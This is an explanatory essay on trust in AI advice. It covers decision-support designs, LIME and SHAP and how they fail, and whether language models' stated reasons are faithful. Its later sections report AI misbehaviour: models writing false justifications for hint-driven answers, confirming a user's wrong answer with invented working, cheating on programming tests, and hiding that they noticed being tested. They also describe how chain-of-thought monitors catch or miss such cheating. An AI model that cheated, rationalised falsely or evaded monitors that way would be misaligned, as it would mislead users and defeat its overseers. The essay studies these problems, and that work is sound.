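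Feedback is therefore promising, but researchers have yet to test it properly. It would be hard to provide in lending, where a default may come years after the decision. A bank could instead train its officers on old files with known outcomes, though these would include only applicants who had received loans.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also try to make people think by changing when the advice appears. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in 2021. One made people wait before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed it only on request, and a third made them give their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the cost-benefit account, a forced pause makes blind acceptance slower,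 so people save less time by not thinking.

A newer experiment casts doubt on the value of having people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read data on 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the others first made their own. About half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students.

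People who decided first were more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions, with odds about 58% higher (estimated effect 0.46 on a log-odds scale, *p* = 0.001). Spillner and colleagues say in their abstract only that they found no evidence of a reduction, which understates a statistically significant increase. Explanations had no detectable effect on overreliance in either group.

The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's view. People and the AI may also have sometimes made the same mistake. Someone who has already wrongly decided that a student will graduate may take the AI's agreement as confirmation, and this counts as overreliance even though the AI did not change that person's mind.

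The result may not hold elsewhere, because all participants saw the same four wrong predictions from a simulated AI and had nothing at stake. According to Spillner and colleagues, Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they decided first, and Green and Chen found that deciding first improved performance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) compared advice that appeared alongside the task with advice that did not, and concluded that no single arrangement suits every use.

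To calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers need people to make a decision before they see the advice, but asking for one may change how people use the advice. In Spillner's experiment, people who decided first reported more trust when they saw explanations (3.34 out of 5, against 3.20 without), while people who were shown the advice from the start reported less trust with explanations (3.09, against 3.25 without). Findings from two-stage experiments may therefore not apply in an office where the officer sees the advice on opening the file.

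A more radical option is to have people and AI judge cases independently and then combine their judgements, instead of using the AI as an adviser. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond AI advice* that this made decisions more accurate. A bank could do this by sending a file to a second officer whenever the first officer and the AI disagreed. Nobody would have to decide how far to trust the AI on a particular file, but errors shared by the officer and the AI would still get through.

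### Sources and evidence from language models

A language model can provide something closer to Fok and Weld's encyclopedia sentence by linking to its sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They chose questions with two possible answers that most people got wrong without help. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, or linked to three sources.

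| Theta's response | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers, since Theta was right half the time. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should do, but people with sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

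When sources were offered, people opened one only 22% to 28% of the time. Some of the effect could therefore come from the presence of links, which many participants said made an answer more credible. But credibility alone would also have raised agreement with wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model cites bad ones.

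Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one response said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned these at random, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

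If people rarely click on links, designers can put the evidence on the same screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open with a click. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The documents showed that this came from a misquoted passage about badly placed windmills. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

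This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They chose to use 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates, but it did affect how much people read. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one.

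Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether it protected people from the AI's errors. The rates are also not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because participants could choose to "do more research" instead of committing to the opposite answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment as a chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

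Easy access to evidence does not guarantee that people judge it well either. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality. Some found documents with statistics more believable, even though they could not tell where the numbers came from.

Experts who have to answer quickly may rely on similar signs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A team that chose the better AI on every question would have scored 78%.

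Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This fits the idea that explanations should give people something to check. But they did not assign explanations at random, and they note that AIs may write better explanations for easier questions. In the recorded discussions, explanations accounted for only 4.4% of decisions to revise an answer, while agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8%.

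The researchers then compared the features of explanations that predicted a correct answer with those that predicted which answer a team would choose. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best predictors of a correct answer. Teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both.

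## Do post-hoc explanation methods describe what the model did?

A highlighted sentence from an encyclopedia can help someone check an AI's answer even if the AI never used that sentence. But many explanations are also claims about the model itself, for example that a high income raised this applicant's score. Researchers have been testing such claims for about a decade, mostly those based on feature attributions. The best-known methods compute something well defined, but people often infer more from the numbers than the definitions support. Some methods for images produce almost the same picture whatever the model has learned.

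### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a loan applicant, the steps are:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the applicant's file, for example with a different income or no credit history.
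2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original file.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few features to those scores.
5. Report the weights. A positive weight means that the feature pushed this applicant towards approval.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten features per case, it recovered more than 90% of the features those models used. They also warned that if a model's behaviour is highly irregular even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple explanation that is faithful.

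*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. SHAP starts from the average, adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the score. The order can change these amounts, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

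Suppose a loan score gains 20 points from income alone, 10 from credit history alone and 50 from both.

| Order | Points added by income | Points added by credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 30 |
| Credit history first | 40 | 10 |
| Average (the attribution) | 30 | 20 |

The general formula for feature *i* out of *n* features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

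where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and *v*(S) is the gain in score from knowing only the features in S. With two features, both weights are ½, so income gets ½ × 20 + ½ × (50 − 10) = 30.

Now take a second model that simply adds 30 points for this income and 20 for this credit history, whatever else is in the file. Its attributions are also 30 and 20, but it responds differently when information is missing:

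| Information in the file | Gain, first model | Gain, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Income and credit history | 50 | 50 |
| Income only | 20 | 30 |
| Credit history only | 10 | 20 |

A loan officer might read "credit history: 20" as meaning that the score would drop by 20 points without it. That is true of the additive model, but the first model's score would drop by 30. The SHAP values are correct for both models, but they reduce three numbers to two, and the officer cannot recover the lost one.

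Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that meet three conditions: they add up to the model's output, they are zero for missing features, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

Using SHAP still involves a choice, because most models cannot run on a file with gaps. The software has to fill the gaps, usually with values from other applicants. A common shortcut treats the features as unrelated, so the model may score people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof does not settle how to score an incomplete file, and that this choice affects the result.

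### Image explanations that ignore the model

A saliency map attributes a model's output to parts of an image by marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise meaningless answers. A map that describes what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

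Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions (for or against the answer) changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

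The test is also flawed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test on images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In a photo of a single bird, almost any method will highlight the bird, so if the map doesn't change during the test, that may be partly due to the photo.

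Newer methods still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared the explanation maps that the SplitLRP method produced before and after. It used three similarity measures, on which 1 means no change. Two were about 0.99 and 1.00, and the third fell to around 0.5.

It is also hard to tell which method is best. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven attribution methods on eight image networks using five metrics. One metric showed no significant difference between the methods (*p* = 0.57), and different methods did well on the others.

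### Models built to hide bias

Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people in their experiment by choosing which explanation to show. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can also make the standard software produce misleading explanations. They built models that decided purely on race or gender, and hid this by exploiting the way LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records that don't look like real ones.

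One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida and came from an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The disguised model based its predictions for real defendants on race alone. Yet LIME ranked an irrelevant feature above race for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. On German loan data, where the model based its decisions on gender, the figures were 91% for LIME and 85% for SHAP.

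Disguising the models against SHAP changed some of their decisions, which matched the original biased ones for only 91% of the defendants and 80% of the loan applicants. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts a defence, though blocking one known trick would not rule out others.

This failure matters to regulators and applicants, who may have to rely on explanations from a company that wants its model approved. It hardly affects honest developers examining their own models. In the German loan example, though, nobody would need an explanation to find the bias. A model that decides by gender alone approves one gender and refuses the other, and counting its real decisions by gender would reveal this.

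### Different reasons for the same decision

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

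Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but some gradient methods produced explanations with almost nothing in common. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would settle such conflicts, 86% of the responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the practitioner did not know.

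Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements mainly to how methods handle interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. In the invented loan score, an interaction leads to three different values for credit history, all correct because each measures something different. Credit history adds 10 points on its own, removing it lowers the score by 30, and SHAP attributes 20 to it.

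An analyst can treat disagreement between explanation methods as a warning. *XALIGN* (2026) displays several methods side by side because conflicts may mark regions where the model has little data or behaves erratically. If the methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but it could still be wrong.

Some of the variation in explanations is noise from random sampling. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), this noise made LIME's results for the same case vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Attributions can also change with the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions and found that their explanations still disagreed.

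Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that a bank could train two equally good models on the same data, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. To be faithful to both models, a feature ranking has to put income first for one and the ratio first for the other, so it can change when the bank retrains. Keeping the ranking the same would mean misdescribing one of the models or declaring a tie. In their credit example, the top feature can flip about half the time when only the random seed used in training changes. They found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

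The proposed repair is to average the attributions over at least 25 models, which brings the flip rate below 1% and reports closely related features as tied. This suits a developer who wants to know what matters in the data, but it is less helpful to a refused applicant, because the average may not describe the model that refused her. The theorem is also about how important features are to a model overall, so it does not necessarily apply to the reasons for one refusal.

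### Questions that attributions cannot answer

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. The proof covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

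A model with one feature is enough to see why. Completeness forces income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average. Suppose she earns £40,000 and scores 60, and the average is 40, so income gets +20. Here are three models that fit:

| Income | Score, model A | Score, model B | Score, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| £40,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| £45,000 | 65 | 60 | 55 |

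A pay rise helps the applicant under model A, does nothing under B and hurts her under C. Income gets an attribution of +20 under all three as long as each model's average score is 40, and that average depends mostly on people whose incomes are very different from hers. The general proof works the same way, by changing the model far from the applicant until the attribution comes out as required.

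Formally, suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model behaves in one way or another. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where these are the rates at which the person correctly recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all the models allowed. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem needs a fairly flexible class of models, which includes most neural networks but not linear models, for which attributions work well.

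Real models might be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They can, since SHAP has both.)

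Anyone with access to the model can easily see how income affects the score by changing the income and running the model again. He and colleagues' loan interface let participants do this, but an applicant who has only a letter with three attributions can't.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended these doubts to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative only if it narrows the models that might be in use to a less complex set, where complexity is roughly how well a set of models can fit random noise. Without assumptions about the model, gradients and counterfactuals fail this standard for differentiable functions, and SHAP fails it for decision trees.

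Suppose a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it would have approved a loan £5,000 smaller. If the model could be arbitrarily erratic, she still doesn't know whether it would have approved a loan £6,000 smaller. The explanation becomes informative if the bank also guarantees that small changes to a file cannot change the score much. SHAP attributions become informative for decision trees with few levels, and gradients become informative if the bank guarantees that they hold throughout a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the right to an explanation.

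Their standard is demanding. The applicant can still use the one fact she has and apply for the smaller loan, but she would be wrong to think she now understands how loan size affects the model's decisions.

### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations "must be wrong," because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

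An explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features, as in the earlier postcode example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Unlike the postcode explanation, which hid a suspicious feature, ProPublica's may have introduced one.

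Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as loan files. Belief in this trade-off leads people to tolerate opaque models. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find problems in the data and make significant improvements.

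Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong. It applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but a counterfactual can be true without being complete. Readable models also have problems. The result of Caraker and colleagues applies to Lasso, a common technique for building short linear models, which can give all the weight to one of two related features. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. Nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a large language model. For loan decisions, though, Rudin's argument is strong, and a bank should at least have to try a readable model before it buys an opaque one.

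### Finding faults during development

The best evidence for attributions comes from people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57% of ordinary websites about the two subjects. Online workers with no training in machine learning improved it by marking irrelevant words for deletion.

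In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without and then with LIME's highlights. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test had no comparison group, so seeing the predictions twice may account for part of the change, but the effect is large.

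Developers don't always do so well. Krishna and colleagues also cite work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists understood these tools poorly and could not use them effectively for debugging. But developers can treat an attribution as a hypothesis to test. If the word "Posting" looks suspicious, they can delete it, retrain the model and test it on new data. If the attribution was misleading, they lose only an afternoon's work.

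This difference largely determines whom each failure harms. Random variation in LIME is a nuisance to developers, who can take more samples. Disagreement between methods is also a nuisance while it stays inside the development team, but it becomes a problem for an applicant when the bank prints one of several competing reasons on a refusal letter. Maps that don't depend on the model mislead developers too, but developers can run a randomisation test, whereas a radiologist sees only a plausible outline. The limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved matters most to applicants, because they need to know what to change and cannot query the model.

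### Calls to give up on explanations for users

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by about 50 researchers, argues that the field should stop using post-hoc explanations to win users' trust. It says the field faces a paradox, because detailed technical explanations can be faithful but most users cannot follow them, and the simplified versions they can follow are unfaithful.

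This claim is partly true by definition, since they say that a model with a completely faithful and understandable explanation would not be a black box. It also leaves out short statements that are true but incomplete. For example, "Without your credit history, you would have scored 30 points less" is easy to understand and exactly right for the first loan model.

Some of their evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They cite the experiment with clinicians and a biased model to argue that explanations can be counterproductive, but the explanations in that experiment only failed to protect the clinicians and did not make matters worse.

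Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools help developers with debugging, and they support continued technical research into how models work. For users, they propose that experts in each field test and certify AI systems. They compare such systems to paracetamol, which people have taken safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

This is performance-based trust with experts running the tests, so it has the usual weaknesses of a track record. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a version of the religion classifier without many of the misleading words. The original scored higher than this version on the standard test (94% to 89%) but lower on the new websites (57% to 69%). A certifier who used only the standard test would have approved the original, while LIME's explanations helped online workers pick the version that did better on the new websites.

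## Can a language model's stated reasons be trusted?

LIME and SHAP examine a model from outside, but a language model can also write its own account of an answer. For many users, that account is the only explanation available. Tests show that these accounts often leave out something that changed the answer. They can still help people catch misbehaviour, because a model sometimes writes down what it is about to do.

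Suppose the bank switches to a language model that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. Before it answers, the model may write a few paragraphs about the applicant's income and debts. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. If the loan officer later asks why the model recommended refusal, it writes an explanation.

A language model produces text piece by piece, using everything it has already written as input, so reasoning written before a recommendation can affect it. But the model may already have determined that it will recommend refusal while processing the applicant's file, and then write reasoning that leads to that recommendation. An explanation written after the recommendation cannot have caused it. The model generates that explanation anew, and its training text contains many examples of people justifying loan decisions but very little about how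 language models make them.

### Testing stated reasons with hints

Researchers usually don't know what caused an answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. They keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
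4. They count how often its written reasoning on those questions mentions the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them, it scores 25%. A careful test also allows for switches that would have happened without the hint, since models do not always give the same answer twice.

The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Biases like these lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these arguments and found only one that mentioned the bias.

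Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Later "reasoning models" learn in training to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

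Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Often they wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. A bank that rewarded its model for agreeing with senior staff could likewise get pages of sensible-looking analysis that never mentions their views.

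### What hint tests miss

A model's written reasoning can reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Suppose a note in the file suggests that the applicant's business is seasonal, and the model finds the seasonal dip in her bank statements and bases its refusal on that. It never mentions the note, but the dip may have been a real cause of the refusal. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that hints can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

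The score also depends on which judge decides whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on open-weight reasoning models. A Claude Sonnet judge rated the written reasoning faithful 69.7% of the time, while a judge that combined keyword matching with a smaller model rated it faithful 82.6% of the time. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Both judges ranked the models in much the same order, so the test is better for comparing models than for measuring how faithful any of them is.

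Even the lower figure is well above what Chen and colleagues found, but the studies used different questions, hints and judges. (*Lie to Me* gives their figure for Claude as 39%, but that was their figure for DeepSeek.) The models also acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning than in their final answers, which matters to a user who reads only the answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without them. It asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued coherently for each. At least one of those arguments must be a rationalisation, probably of a bias towards answering yes. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% among models in commercial use, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it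 wrote out its reasoning.

This is the same Claude model that mentioned hints 25% of the time. The two results are compatible because the paired questions detect a bias only if it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself. A loan model that consistently marked down self-employed applicants and always gave a different reason would pass this test.

These percentages may not hold for the newest models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In the newer models, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared, including five of the nine about reasoning.

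### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests show that a model's stated reasons leave things out, but they don't show how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable stand-in for the network from components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, then traced how those components affected each other.

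To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, 5, from the fact that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The model had learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors in training, and it had learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written. Nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method, so the mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model was lying.

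The schoolbook account is a good way to check the sum but a poor guide to when the model will fail. A user who believed it would expect mistakes on sums with a lot of carrying, but the method the model actually used should be most likely to fail when its estimate falls about halfway between two numbers with the right last digit, such as 85 and 95. Similarly, a loan model could explain a refusal by reciting the bank's published criteria. A loan officer could check those against the file but would not learn which applicants the model tends to misjudge.

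Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, the model had to find a cosine, multiply it by 5 and round down, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model could not work out the cosine. Its internal activity showed that it took the user's 4, divided it by 5 to get 0.8, and wrote that down as the cosine. The written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation that confirmed the user's answer.

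These are single cases from one small model, and the readable model used in its place only approximates the real network. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Is written reasoning still worth reading?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning should not count as an explanation of how it reached its answer. About a quarter of the recent papers they surveyed treated it as one. They cite the hint tests, and also argue that because a language model does many calculations in parallel, a single line of text is unlikely to report them all. They want causal checks, such as altering a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

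Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that written reasoning is incomplete but argue that developers should use it to watch for misbehaviour. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce the next piece of text.
2. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and it can keep them in the text it writes.
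3. Some serious misbehaviour, such as a long sabotage plan, would need that many steps.
4. Parts of the plan are therefore likely to appear in the text, where a person or another model can read them.

Hint tests are weak evidence against this argument, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing any steps. It can therefore leave the hint out of its stated reasoning and still use it.

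The two papers need different things from the text. To explain an answer, written reasoning has to include the factors that actually decided it. To be useful for monitoring, it only has to contain signs of misbehaviour more often when the model is misbehaving than when it is not. Suppose an AI agent does 10,000 programming jobs and cheats on 100 of them. A monitor that reads its written reasoning flags 60 of those 100 jobs, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

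| | Jobs | Jobs with cheating | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Flagged | 159 | 60 | 38% |
| Not flagged | 9,841 | 40 | 0.4% |

The reasoning shows no sign of 40% of the cheating, which is far too much for an explanation to leave out, but a flag still raises the probability that a job involved cheating from 1% to 38%. So Barez and Korbak can both be right. Clean-looking reasoning does not prove good behaviour, because 40 of the unflagged jobs involved cheating.

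Evidence on how well monitoring works is mixed. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes 2025 research by OpenAI on a model that cheated by quitting tests early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

A more recent test had the opposite result. Exame reports that in a security simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. Plausible reasons for a bad action may also have persuaded the monitor, much as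 fluent explanations can persuade people.

The argument from necessity may also be getting weaker, because it applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

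Training can make a model's stated reasons less reliable. In the OpenAI research, penalising a model for what it wrote reduced its cheating, but the model stopped mentioning the cheating that remained. Models may also become able to control what they write. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its reasoning on request, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. He still thinks monitoring can track specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with evaluations, if developers make the monitors more capable as the models grow.

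### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model does more of its work without writing anything down, developers will have to look inside it. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. That has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that a Google DeepMind team had made a year earlier.

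Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that networks are much less tangled than the field had believed. A preliminary audit of one language model estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron responses it examined had one main function. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work solid but overstated in places. Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why a model refused an applicant, since that depends on how a great many neurons combine.

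Anthropic has made more progress by translating internal activity into text. When a language model processes a file, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model to work as a pair:

activations → written description → rebuilt activations

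One copy writes the description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from it alone. Training rewards the pair for matching the originals as closely as possible. If the description leaves out something important that the numbers encode, the second copy will rebuild them less accurately.

The method is promising because it does not require the model under study to report on itself. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post, reports that this happened in 26% of cases on one set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

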